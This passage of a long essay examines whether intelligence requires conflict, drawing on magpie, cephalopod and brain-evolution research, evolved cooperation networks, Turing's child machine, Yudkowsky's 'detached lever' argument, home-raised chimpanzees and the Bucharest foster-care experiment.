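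The groups had 3 to 12 members, and birds in larger groups scored better. According to *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, differences in food intake, body size, fear of new objects or time spent on the task could not explain this. Smulders asks whether the factor behind all four scores is cognitive, since a more motivated bird might also need fewer attempts. The effect seems to develop as the birds grow. *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* found that group size predicted scores 300 days after the birds left the nest, but not after 100 or 200 days.

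The same population also provides some direct but mixed evidence about conflict. *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* found that birds that were often the target of aggression learned faster, but birds involved in aggression with many different group members learned more slowly. Fledglings that received aggression from more birds scored higher at 300 days, as did those that responded to the calls of more birds. Perhaps a bird that others chase learns to recognise the signs of an attack, and this helps it learn other associations. But nobody assigned magpies to peaceful or quarrelsome groups, so other differences between the birds could explain the results. *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* examined conflict with outsiders and found no relationship between test scores and how often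 magpies met other groups and other species.

### Octopuses live alone but have enemies

Octopuses solve problems, use tools, navigate and sometimes play, yet they live mostly alone. They get little or no parental care, and many die after breeding once. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, so their abilities evolved separately from ours.

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of cephalopod brains so far, covering octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, searched 3,933 papers and found adult brain measurements for 79 species. They then estimated how brain size varied with habitat and sociality, allowing for body size and shared ancestry. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than open-water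 species, by an estimated 0.58 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale (95 per cent credible interval 0.08 to 1.07). The estimate for living in schools was −0.26, but its interval ran from −0.60 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with no effect. The schooling estimate was similar among squid and cuttlefish alone, so it was not due only to solitary, large-brained octopuses.

Basava and colleagues think the seafloor matters because it offers more food and a more complicated environment in which to find it. An animal that can learn how to get that food can support a larger brain. They do not claim their data prove this, since larger brains might instead have allowed some species to move into difficult habitats. The 79 species are also only about a tenth of those alive today, and the data for most of them come from one animal.

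Cephalopods show that an animal can have a large brain and flexible behaviour without a complex social life, but not that it can have them without opponents. Fish eat soft-bodied octopuses and compete with them for prey. Basava and colleagues also found reports of cannibalism in 21 of their 79 species, with little information either way about the rest. Some squid and cuttlefish deceive rivals when they mate. Piero Amodio, Markus Boeckle and colleagues argued in *Grow Smart and Die Young* (2019) that losing the external shell exposed the ancestors of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish to more predators and let them exploit difficult new habitats, and that this combination favoured intelligence.

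Someone who thinks intelligence needs conflict can argue that the octopus had an arms race with fish. Basava and colleagues tried to count the kinds of predator each species faces, but the records were too patchy for a firm answer, so their data cannot separate the effect of food that is hard to get from that of predators that are hard to escape. A predator is also a different sort of opponent from Humphrey's clever companion. Many sea animals, and the gazelles that cheetahs hunt, have lived with predators for a very long time without becoming especially intelligent.

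Octopuses are unusual, and most of the evidence from other animals favours some link between intelligence and social life. Basava and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a positive relationship between sociality and cognition across species, within species and during development. Most of the studies it included were of primates, other mammals and birds.

### A model of human brain growth

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to move beyond correlations and identify causes. Their model starts from the fact that a kilogram of brain tissue uses about ten times as much energy as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. Natural selection should therefore favour a large brain only if it helps its owner obtain at least the extra energy it uses.

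The model follows a population of females whose bodies consist of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills. A female uses these skills to obtain energy, which she can spend on growing any of the three tissues or on having offspring. She faces four kinds of challenge:

- alone against nature, such as digging up roots
- with a partner against nature, such as hunting together
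- against another individual, such as outwitting her for food
- with a partner against another pair

González-Forero and Gardner fixed the share of each challenge and let the females' growth strategy evolve, meaning how much energy they put into each tissue at each age. This gave a predicted brain and body mass. They repeated the process with combinations of shares across the whole range to find the one whose predictions were closest to real adult women. In the best fit, about 60 per cent of the challenges were individuals facing nature alone, 30 per cent were cooperation against nature, 10 per cent were competition between groups and almost none were competition between individuals. This combination predicted a brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with an observed 1.31.

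The figures of 60 per cent for nature and 30 per cent for cooperation are shares of the challenges that the simulated females faced, not shares of the brain growth that each caused. In the best-fitting scenario, only the solitary challenges against nature made brains bigger. Cooperation made them smaller, because a female who can rely on her partner's skills saves energy by growing a smaller brain. The best fit includes cooperation because it helps bring the predicted brain and body down to human size.

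Competition between individuals enlarged brains under some assumptions, but it also shrank bodies, and the result did not look human. When competition was more frequent, the arms race could end itself, because energy became so hard to win from large-brained competitors that a brain no longer brought in as much energy as it used. Females then evolved to breed early with hardly any brain growth. Sutskever's "potentially without bound" leaves out this need for energy, which an ape can meet only by finding more food, whereas a developer can buy more computing power.

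In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolved only when a young female who already had many skills still gained a good deal from learning another. They suggest that culture might make this possible, because a child surrounded by skilled people always has something left to learn. The model does not include culture, so this is an interpretation of one of its assumptions.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extended the model to follow evolution step by step. Adult brains in the model grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, and different settings reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species, our own and six of its relatives and ancestors. Selection in this version acts on the number of mature egg follicles, which determines fertility, and never directly on brain size. Under difficult ecological conditions,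 and perhaps with culture, genes that lead to more follicles late in life also lead to larger brains, so larger brains evolve as a by-product.

This surprising result depends heavily on how the model defines success. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, so selection can act directly only on follicles, though skill still matters because it supplies the energy for growth. The model also leaves out much of what Humphrey and the Machiavellians had in mind. Its females compete for energy but not for rank or mates, and they do not choose partners, lie or keep track of who cheated them. A model that included these things might give rivalry a larger role.

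In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) recommend building several such models and keeping the ones that best match the fossil record and the growth of living people. So far they have only one model that makes such predictions, and its good fit cannot rule out a social model that nobody has built yet.

### Small networks that learn whom to trust

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) modelled the decision whether to cooperate with a particular partner, which is missing from González-Forero's work. They evolved small neural networks (programs made of connected units) in two games where each player either cooperates or defects. Each network played repeated rounds against every other network in a population of 50.

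| Outcome of a round | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 points each | 5 points each |
| One defects | Defector 7, cooperator 1 | Defector 8, cooperator 2 |
| Both defect | 2 points each | 1 point each |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the snowdrift game, a player does better by cooperating if the other defects, just as a driver would rather clear the snow alone than stay stuck behind it.

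Each network received its own and its opponent's scores from the last round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. It could evolve up to ten units for calculation and ten for memory. A network with none always cooperated or always defected. McNally and colleagues used the number of units as a rough measure of intelligence and penalised networks for each one, so extra units could spread only if their benefit exceeded the penalty. They ran each game ten times, for 50,000 generations each time.

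Larger networks had the greatest advantage when cooperation was rising from a low level. Memory is of little use when everyone defects, because there is nobody worth cooperating with. Once some players cooperate, a network with memory can cooperate with them and defect against the rest. Many networks evolved something like tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, though they often retaliated only after two or more defections. As cooperation became common, simple networks that always cooperated also did well, because they avoided the penalty for having memory. Defectors then exploited them, and the cycle began again.

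Complex strategies also favoured other complex strategies that could outwit them, which produced an arms race. Some networks cooperated at first to gain their opponents' cooperation and then defected. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks grew stronger as tit-for-tat and similar strategies became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. When cooperation was rarer, meaner strategies that still responded to the opponent started the selection for larger networks.

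This is some of the best evidence that conflict favours intelligence, but it does not support the claim that constant conflict does. The networks needed memory because their opponents were sometimes worth helping and sometimes not. McNally and colleagues add that close kinship may limit the evolution of intelligence, since relatives can evolve to cooperate unconditionally. The mole-rat colonies are consistent with this.

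The model shows that such a process can work, but it doesn't show that the process made primates intelligent. The networks had no food to find and only one kind of decision to make, so any advantage had to be social. McNally and colleagues suggest that intelligence that evolved for one social task might make others possible, but the networks in each population played only one game, so the experiment didn't test whether they could do anything else.

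### Learning from others instead of outwitting them

The cultural intelligence hypothesis proposes that social animals might also need large brains because they learn from each other. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) modelled a version in which brains evolve to store useful knowledge, whether an animal discovers it or copies it. In most of the simulations, animals relied mainly on their own trial and error, which could still lead to large brains in a rich environment. Basava and colleagues based their prediction about cephalopods on that result. Animals came to rely mostly on copying in a narrower range of conditions, and the runaway growth of culture seen in humans arose in a still narrower one. Runaway growth required accurate copying and a choice of individuals to copy who knew different things.

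In such a model, group size and brain size are correlated because a larger group has more knowledge to copy. Dunbar's correlation could therefore arise without individuals competing to outwit one another.

Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues (2007) tested the cultural hypothesis by giving the same battery of tasks to toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans. The toddlers did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts, but much better on social tasks, such as copying a solution they had been shown or using a gesture to find a reward. If humans were simply cleverer in every way, the toddlers should have done better on the physical tasks too. According to the cultural hypothesis, human children start with a special talent for learning from people, and much of their later advantage in other areas comes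 from what they learn that way.

The tasks mostly involved a helpful adult, so they are closer to learning from others than to outwitting them. They do not separate the two completely, because someone who can work out what another person intends can use that ability to learn from her or to cheat her. The experimenters were also human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children than for the apes.

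### What comparisons between species leave open

Related species are not independent pieces of evidence. Wolves, jackals and foxes may all be fairly social and large-brained because they inherited both traits from one ancestor, in which case a dozen such species would be evidence of only one evolutionary event. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* describes an earlier finding that social carnivores have larger brains, and reports that the trend disappeared when other researchers excluded the dog family from the analysis. Modern methods account for shared ancestry, but they can't establish which trait came first. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that brains might have grown for other reasons and then made larger groups possible. Other primates' brains may also have grown for different reasons than ours did.

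Brain size is also an uncertain guide to intelligence. Basava and colleagues describe a comparison of mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted self-control. Brain size relative to body size, which many studies of brain evolution rely on, was not a strong predictor, and group size did not predict self-control. Two brains of the same volume can also differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons connect.

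Nearly all of this evidence concerns the evolution of a species rather than the lifetime of an individual. A camel calf born beside a river still inherits the ability to go for long periods without drinking, and a child could similarly inherit abilities that evolved through rivalry among its ancestors. The magpie research comes closer to testing what an individual needs, because it compared birds of one species that grew up in different company. But all of those birds had some company and some conflict.

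## Comparing the training of a machine with the raising of a child

Alan Turing compared machines with children before any machine could learn much. He wrote in a 1948 report, unpublished in his lifetime according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. He reasoned that people absorb techniques from those around them. A boy who grew up alone would have to invent counting, knots and cooking for himself, and he wouldn't get far. He would need other people who know things, but they wouldn't have to oppose him.

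Turing turned this into a plan for building a machine in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He estimated that about sixty programmers might need fifty years to write a program that could pass for a human in written conversation, even if they never threw any work away. He suggested that it would be quicker to simulate a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, because then the program could be short. Experimenters would build one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. This resembles evolution, but Turing expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

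Turing imagined a sheltered education for the machine. He joked that it could not go to school because the other children would make fun of it, so it would need private tuition. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, to show that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

Turing also argued that rewards and punishments can be only part of teaching. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information the pupil can receive. Suppose a boy has to discover a poem of 1,000 letters by asking yes-or-no questions, and is hit for every "no". Five answers are enough to identify one letter, so he may need 5,000 answers and would be very sore by the end. Reading him the poem would be much easier. Turing called channels like this "unemotional" and thought that a child machine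 would need them.

The same limit applies to contests. Without draws, a chess game can only end in a win or a loss, so a player who learned only from results would learn very little per game. Players also learn from their opponents' moves, but a book of good games contains such moves too. Turing noted that many people would start with an abstract activity such as chess, while others would give the machine sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child. He thought both approaches were worth trying.

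### Teaching without an opponent

Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett (2014), in *Raising AI*, developed the friendly version of the comparison in more detail. They distinguish potential intelligence, the most that a system could achieve in its lifetime, from realised intelligence, which is what it shows at a given moment. A baby has the potential of an adult but has realised little of it, and how much she eventually realises depends largely on how people raise her. Bieger and colleagues expect the same of some AI systems, and they describe nine ways in which a tutor can help. A piano teacher could use all of them:

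| Method | What the piano teacher might do |
|---|---|
| Heuristic rewarding | Praise each correct bar instead of waiting for a perfect performance |
| Decomposition | Have the pupil practise each hand separately |
| Simplification | Start with an easier arrangement of the piece |
| Situation selection | Go back to the bars where the pupil stumbles |
| Teleoperation | Move the pupil's fingers to the right keys |
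| Demonstration | Play the piece while the pupil watches |
| Coaching | Call out the notes as the pupil plays |
| Explanation | Explain beforehand how to count the rhythm |
| Cooperation | Play the left hand while the pupil plays the right |

None of these methods requires the teacher to work against the pupil. Situation selection comes closest to what an opponent does. A tennis player who notices her rival's weak backhand will keep hitting the ball to it, which gives him plenty of practice at his worst stroke. But a coach who wants him to improve can give him the same practice.

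Bieger and colleagues tried seven of the methods on a simple reinforcement learner, which had to cross a grid, solve a small sliding puzzle, or do one after the other. In their examples, tutoring reduced the number of steps the learner needed to reach perfect behaviour, though sometimes the learner did better without help. They chose the examples to illustrate the methods, and they warn that the examples are not an experimental study. A tutor can also teach the wrong thing. For example, a chess pupil rewarded for capturing pieces may pass up a winning move to capture more. Human tutors are also slow, so a program that takes thousands of steps a second might need fewer steps but more hours to learn with a tutor.

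Their results show that a learner can get useful feedback and well-chosen challenges from a teacher who is trying to help it. But their learner never trained against an opponent, so the results can't show whether tutoring works better than rivalry. It also wasn't tested on unfamiliar kinds of task.

### Children who resist their parents

Another version of the comparison, which comes from thinking about how to give AI good values, does involve conflict. Parents want their children to share their values, but children think for themselves. Suppose the daughter of religious parents wants to convert to another religion, and they argue against it. If she still wants to convert two years later, they may decide that she is sincere and accept it, and their own views may change a little too.

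On this account, the struggle is useful to both sides. The parents' resistance tests whether their daughter's new belief can withstand opposition from other people, and her resistance tests their beliefs in the same way. Over many generations, a culture keeps the ideas that survive such fights. The example also suggests a difficulty for developers. They usually train a system to maximise a fixed measure, whereas the parents began with a fairly clear aim, to pass on their religion, and then changed their minds about what they wanted.

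This argument is about values and culture more than intelligence. The daughter could already reason, plan and learn when the quarrel began. Two years of quarrelling may have made her better at debate, but the argument does not depend on that, and it gives no reason to expect her to improve at mathematics or at navigating an unfamiliar city. Surviving a quarrel is also a weak test of an idea's quality, because a belief can survive through its holders' stubbornness or their opponents' fatigue as well as through being true.

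### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, argued in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) that the comparison with children leaves out what makes upbringing work. The title refers to a science fiction story in which a captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pries off the lever that controls this ability and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to.

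Yudkowsky thinks upbringing is a lever of this kind. He starts with a point from evolutionary biology, that a conditional response is more complicated than an unconditional one. An animal that always has thick fur needs genes for growing it. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather also needs a way to sense the cold and trigger the growth. Someone who sees the fur appear whenever the weather turns cold may conclude that the cold produces it, and overlook the genes.

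According to Yudkowsky, kindness tends to make children kind because evolution gave people a tendency to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred. Children also do more than copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing an improvised mixture of languages turn it into a creole, a true language with a grammar that the mixture lacked. A lizard would learn nothing from college because it lacks the machinery to respond to teaching.

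People easily forget this machinery because they can't see it and because all normal children have it. Parents' behaviour does vary, so it seems to explain everything. A developer who gives an AI system kind but strict parents has therefore copied the parents' behaviour but not the machinery that responds to it. A system whose sole aim is to make paperclips will still have that aim after a loving childhood. The developer could try to build in the human response to kindness, but Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to build a system that is kind however people treat it.

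This contradicts Turing's hope that a child's mind consists mostly of blank pages. In Yudkowsky's view, an unprogrammed computer is ignorant, but that doesn't make it ready to learn. Children misbehave partly to find out what their parents will let them get away with. Yudkowsky thought it would be stupid and dangerous to build an AI that did this, since it could simply ask.

Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with kindness, but his reasoning also applies to intelligence. If quarrels with a brother make a boy think harder, this may be because boys hate losing and naturally try to guess what a brother will do next. A program without such responses might gain nothing from a quarrel. However, a machine might also develop without rivals an ability that children develop only with them, just as some animals grow thick fur whatever the weather.

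### What childhood can still contribute

Someone can accept this objection and still think that childhood matters. One proposal for making AI safe is to find out which innate drives make people care about each other, build those drives into the system, and give it suitable experience. Experience clearly shapes people. Those from different cultures have different ideas about how to live, and the cases of feral children and Romanian orphanages suggest that extreme early conditions can do severe harm. But childhood does not determine everything, since many people change their habits and beliefs after they leave home.

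Children may learn more by watching people than by interacting with them. Some anthropologists report that deliberate teaching is rare in most societies. A girl can learn a lot about bargaining, for instance, by standing next to her mother at a market stall, though she still has to pay attention, guess what the stallholder will say next and practise later with her friends.

If watching is enough for most purposes, an AI system might learn from videos much of what people learn in childhood. A system that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain could have twenty years of experience in about a week, but only if it did not have to wait for people to reply. Nobody knows whether this would work, and some skills probably need real interaction. But conflict is a form of interaction, so if children learn mostly by watching, their own conflicts can account for only a small part of what they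 learn, though they would still see other people's conflicts.

### Apes in human homes

Several families have raised chimpanzees. *The Ape and the Child* (Kellogg and Kellogg, 1933) describes the most careful comparison. Winthrop Kellogg, a psychologist, and his wife Luella became interested in children who had reportedly grown up in the wild. One of them, the boy of Aveyron, was about 11 or 12 when hunters found him in a French forest in 1799, and he never fully adapted to society despite long and patient teaching. Life in the forest might have damaged his mind, or his parents might have abandoned him because he was already disabled. Leaving a healthy baby in the jungle could settle the question but would be outrageous, so the Kelloggs did the reverse and brought a baby ape into a human home.

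The ape, a female called Gua, was seven and a half months old when the Kelloggs took her from her mother in June 1931. For nine months she lived with them and their son Donald, who was two and a half months older. They dressed her, bathed her, pushed her in a pram and helped her learn to walk upright. They never kept her in a cage or treated her as a pet. She learned to use a spoon gradually at meals, as a child does, instead of through drills.

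The Kelloggs gave Gua and Donald a set of developmental tests for children every month. At the first testing, the two did equally well on all but seven items, with Gua ahead on four and Donald on three. Over the next eight testings, Donald passed 46 new tests and Gua passed 42. The Kelloggs also counted the times one moved ahead of the other, which came to 23 for Donald and 15 for Gua. They warned that these totals did not mean Gua was two-thirds as intelligent as Donald.

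The Kelloggs examined language separately. By the end, Donald responded to phrases containing 107 different words and Gua to phrases containing 95, though the two probably recognised many phrases only as whole patterns of sound. They also made up names for three unfamiliar objects, such as "reet" for a piece of garden hose. After nearly 100 trials with each object, neither Donald nor Gua did much better than chance.

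Gua was better than Donald at eating with a spoon, opening doors and letting people know she needed the toilet. She also matured faster, which may explain some of her lead. She was worse at handling and exploring objects, paying attention for long and imitating, and she did not learn to speak. Kellogg and Kellogg concluded that living in a human home had brought out many childlike abilities she would not have developed otherwise. But they could not attribute to that home any of the ways she fell short of human standards. According to Time's *Babe & Ape*, she behaved like a child except where the structure of her body and brain prevented it.

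This is roughly what Yudkowsky's argument predicts. Some parts of a human upbringing worked on Gua, because chimpanzees share much of our biology, and other parts did not. Donald may have been the better imitator. *The Last Distinction* reports that the Kelloggs ended the study because he seemed to be picking up more behaviour from Gua than she was from him. They advised anyone repeating it to use older children, who would be less inclined to copy the ape.

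The Kelloggs' study involved one ape and one child, and it ended before either was two. The ape, Gua, had also spent her first months in a cage, and the Kelloggs would have preferred one no more than a month old. In 1947, Keith and Cathy Hayes began raising a newborn chimpanzee, Viki, as a child. Viki learned to say only a few words.

Speech might be an unfair test, because a chimpanzee's mouth and throat are poorly suited to it. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace used sign language with a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim spent 18 months of his infancy with a family in New York, his biographer told Salon (2008). Science News' *A 'talking' ape's death signals the end of an era* reports that Terrace concluded Nim had learned to make signs for food and other rewards but had not learned language. Terrace also found that the teachers had unintentionally prompted many of the responses they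 wanted.

These apes had company, teaching and some opposition. The Kelloggs forbade Gua to do certain things and scolded her when she made mistakes, and she could be sly. So a human upbringing, including its conflicts, was not enough to give a chimpanzee human intelligence. The studies can't show whether the apes needed conflict to learn what they did, because nobody raised a similar ape in a home without conflict.

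### How far does the objection apply to language models?

Yudkowsky used the word "apple" to explain his objection. A person who reads the word recalls what they know about how apples look, feel and taste. In 2008 some programmers were still trying to give computers knowledge by typing in statements such as "an apple is a fruit". Yudkowsky replied that the word is only a lever, which does nothing in a computer that lacks the machinery for understanding apples. He did not deny that a computer could have such machinery.

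Language models do not fit this description well, because their developers don't type in facts about apples. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until it predicts text better. To predict how a recipe will continue, the model has to develop some internal way to track what apples are and what happens to them in an oven. It has never tasted an apple, but it can suggest how to store apples over winter or what to use instead in a cake. So text can help build the machinery as well as operate it. Pretraining is also an extreme version of Turing's "unemotional" channel, since the model receives far more information from text than anyone could convey with rewards and punishments.

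A model can write a comforting letter, although nobody has ever comforted it. It did not need a child's evolved response to kindness, because it learned from the writing of people who had that response. This weakens Yudkowsky's objection for behaviour learned from text. Conflict may also play an indirect role in that learning, since some of the text records people's disputes.

The objection is stronger when developers want to raise a model by treating it like a child. A boy whose mother scolds him for lying may feel ashamed and remember it for years. A model may apologise when a user scolds it, because apologies often follow scoldings in human writing. But the conversation does not normally change the numbers inside the model, so the model may make the same mistake with the next user. If developers do train the model on the conversation, it could learn to stop making the mistake or only to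 apologise better, depending on what they reward.

A model also learns nothing lasting from conflict unless a training procedure changes the model in response. When a model loses an argument, the procedure determines whether the model becomes better at reasoning or only at persuading whoever judged the argument.

### What the comparison would have to show

The comparison with children supports the claim about conflict only if conflict itself improves children's general ability. Evidence that children do badly without company does not show this, because a baby whom everyone ignores misses out on conversation, play and comfort as well as conflict, and the lack of any of these could explain why she falls behind. Better evidence would come from comparing children who had equally attentive parents and equally rich surroundings but different amounts of conflict.

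The benefit of conflict would also have to come from something that works in a machine. If quarrels help children because they hate to lose, developers would need to give the machine some equivalent of that feeling. If quarrels help because they present problems of the right difficulty, a tutor could give a machine such problems instead. Anyone who claims that conflict is necessary would have to identify a benefit that no friendly teacher could provide.

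## What infants deprived of care show

People who argue that minds need company, including those who make the argument about AI, often point to orphans. Many children who spent their first years in bad institutions scored far below average on intelligence tests and did better after they moved to families. One study of such children is a randomised experiment, which is rare in research on upbringing. How this evidence bears on the need for conflict depends on what the children lacked.

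*Differential Associations of Deprivation and Threat With Cognitive Control and Fear Conditioning* defines deprivation as the absence or limited complexity of the mental and social stimulation that a young child can normally expect. It distinguishes this from threat, which means harm or the danger of harm.

Romanian institutions under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu were an extreme case. Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) report in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* that most children there had extremely poor hygiene, too little food, and little personal care or mental stimulation. Staff often kept them in cots without toys. Institutions in other countries may provide enough food and medicine but still have too few caregivers, who feed all the children and put them to bed on the same fixed schedule. When a baby cries in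 a family, somebody usually picks her up, talks to her and tries to find out what is wrong. In an institution like this, she may cry until she gives up. She misses being comforted and spoken to, and she misses the chance to learn that her actions have an effect.

*Case report*, a paper about improving institutions in Kazakhstan, summarises the damage to children in institutions across Russia, Eastern Europe, Latin America and Asia. About nine in ten children raised in families are ahead of the typical child in a traditional institution.

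In the 1940s the psychoanalyst René Spitz used the word "hospitalism" for the decline of infants who stayed in institutions without enough social stimulation. He compared babies in a foundling home, where a few nurses looked after many children, with babies in a prison nursery, whose own mothers cared for them. The foundling home babies fell far behind, and many died. His reports influenced the care of young children, but they are weak evidence. The two groups came from different backgrounds, infection as well as neglect harmed the foundling home babies, and Spitz described his methods poorly.

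Later studies mostly compared children who left institutions at different ages. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reports that children adopted at older ages generally had lower IQs. But families may prefer to adopt lively babies who smile at visitors, and those babies might have scored higher wherever they grew up.

### The Bucharest experiment

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by choosing at random which children went to foster families. It began in 2001 with 187 children aged between 6 and 31 months in six institutions. The researchers excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. They drew numbers from a hat to assign 68 of the remaining 136 to foster care and the other 68 to the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. They also followed 72 children of similar age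 who had always lived with their own parents.

Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the project created its own. It recruited 56 foster families and paid the foster parents a salary. Social workers visited every week at first, and they encouraged the parents to form a loving and lasting relationship with the child.

The experiment raised an ethical question because it left half of the children in institutions. The Romanian official responsible for child protection had invited the researchers because the government was debating whether foster care was better than institutions. The project never prevented the authorities from moving a child to a family, and it guaranteed that no child it placed in foster care would go back to an institution.

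Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average before the experiment starts, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. Both groups should have about the same proportion of lively babies, babies born early and babies whose mothers drank during pregnancy. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the cause must be something that followed from the assignment.

The table shows average scores. The scores for age 18 come from *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022). The score at 42 months is a developmental quotient, which compares a child's level with her age. For example, a 40-month-old who performs like a typical 30-month-old scores 75.

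| Group | 42 months | 54 months (IQ) | 18 years (IQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to usual care | 77.1 | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| Assigned to foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 | 94.8 |

The children took a different test at each of these ages, so the falling numbers are not evidence that anyone became less able. The important comparison is between the top two rows. At 54 months the foster care group was ahead by nearly 8 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time if foster care had no effect. At age 18 the gap was about 9 points. That analysis included only 95 of the 136 children, so the estimate is rough, and the data are compatible with any effect between about 1 and 17 points.

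These figures probably understate how much better a family is than an institution, because many children in the usual care group also moved to families. By 54 months only 20 of the 68 were still in institutions, while 31 had moved to families and 17 had dropped out of the study. The researchers kept counting each child in her original group. Excluding those who moved would have lost the benefit of randomisation, because the authorities did not choose them by lot. By age 18 all but 13 of the usual care group had moved to families, according to *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023). That analysis combined the results from 30 months to 18 years and found no sign that the benefit faded. This is unusual, because the gains from early programmes for disadvantaged children often disappear.

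The gap between the foster children and those who had never lived in an institution is much larger, at 28 points at 54 months, but it is harder to interpret because children were not randomly assigned to these two groups. The children from institutions had weighed about 570 grams less at birth on average, so some of their difficulties may have begun in the womb.

### Does it matter when a child leaves?

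Children who joined their foster families earlier tended to have higher IQs. At 54 months of age, the average IQ was 84.8 for children who had moved before 18 months, 86.7 for those who had moved between 18 and 24 months, 78.1 for those who had moved between 24 and 30 months, and 71.5 for those who had moved after 30 months.

This looks like a sensitive period, a time when the brain especially needs a certain kind of experience, that ends at about age two. But the last group had only eight children, and the differences among the four groups at 54 months were small enough to be due to chance, though those at 42 months were not. The researchers preferred the simpler conclusion that earlier placement is better. Humphreys and colleagues found a similar pattern at age 18, with IQ about 0.8 points lower for every extra month before placement, though this result was borderline statistically significant.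 The researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children went to foster families, but they did not randomize age at placement, so the evidence about age is weaker than the evidence about foster care.

### Which part of foster care helped?

Humphreys and colleagues also examined why foster care raised IQ. Observers had rated how well caregivers cared for the children in early childhood, and these ratings statistically accounted for 49 per cent of the effect at 18. How securely the children were attached to a caregiver at 42 months accounted for 71 per cent. The two figures overlap because good care makes children more secure. The children's height, weight and head size did not account for the effect in the same way, which is some evidence against better food as the explanation.

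Nobody randomised the quality of care within each group, however. A quick, responsive child may draw more attention from her foster mother, so the child's ability may partly cause the better care. Humphreys and colleagues also say they can't rule out better nutrition, schools or neighbourhoods as causes. Still, the best available explanation of the gain is that somebody responded to the child and comforted her, which is nearly the opposite of having a rival.

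Those assigned to foster care also functioned better in everyday life at 18, according to PsyPost's *severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, a news report from July 2026. The project has since followed its participants to an average age of 22.6, but *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* covers their physical health rather than their IQ. One unfavorable finding was that the foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the group assigned to usual care.

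### Romanian children who grew up in Britain

After Ceaușescu fell at the end of 1989, British families adopted children from Romanian institutions. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children from Romania, along with 52 British adoptees who had not suffered deprivation. The Romanian children were between two weeks and 43 months old when they arrived.

This was a natural experiment, similar to a randomised one. Most of the children had entered institutions within weeks of birth, at an average age of about ten days according to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*, so their parents probably didn't give them up because of a visible disability. When they could leave depended largely on when the regime fell, so children who had spent three years in an institution differed from those who had spent three months there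 mainly in having been born earlier.

Sonuga-Barke and colleagues divided the Romanian children into 67 who had spent less than six months in an institution, including 21 who came directly from their homes, and 98 who had spent longer. The researchers assessed the children at ages 6, 11 and 15, and again at 22 to 25. Those with less than six months of deprivation were much like the British adoptees at every assessment.

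Those with more than six months of deprivation were much more likely than the British adoptees to have an IQ below 80 at ages 6 and 11. This difference had disappeared by adulthood, but the group still had more symptoms of autism, more trouble with attention and a greater tendency to be too friendly with strangers. Emotional problems were no more common in this group than in the others at age 6, but were three to four times as common in adulthood. About 36 per cent were unemployed, compared with 14 per cent of the British adoptees. But 15 of the 72 who took part as adults had shown none of these problems at any age.

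The recovery in IQ was less complete than the earlier result suggests. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (Mackes, Golm and colleagues, 2020) reports brain scans of 67 of the adults who had lived in Romanian institutions and 21 of the British adoptees. The Romanian group's average IQ was about 11 points lower. The two results are compatible because Sonuga-Barke and colleagues counted only people whose IQ was below 80, which leaves out someone who has an IQ of 99 but would otherwise have had 110.

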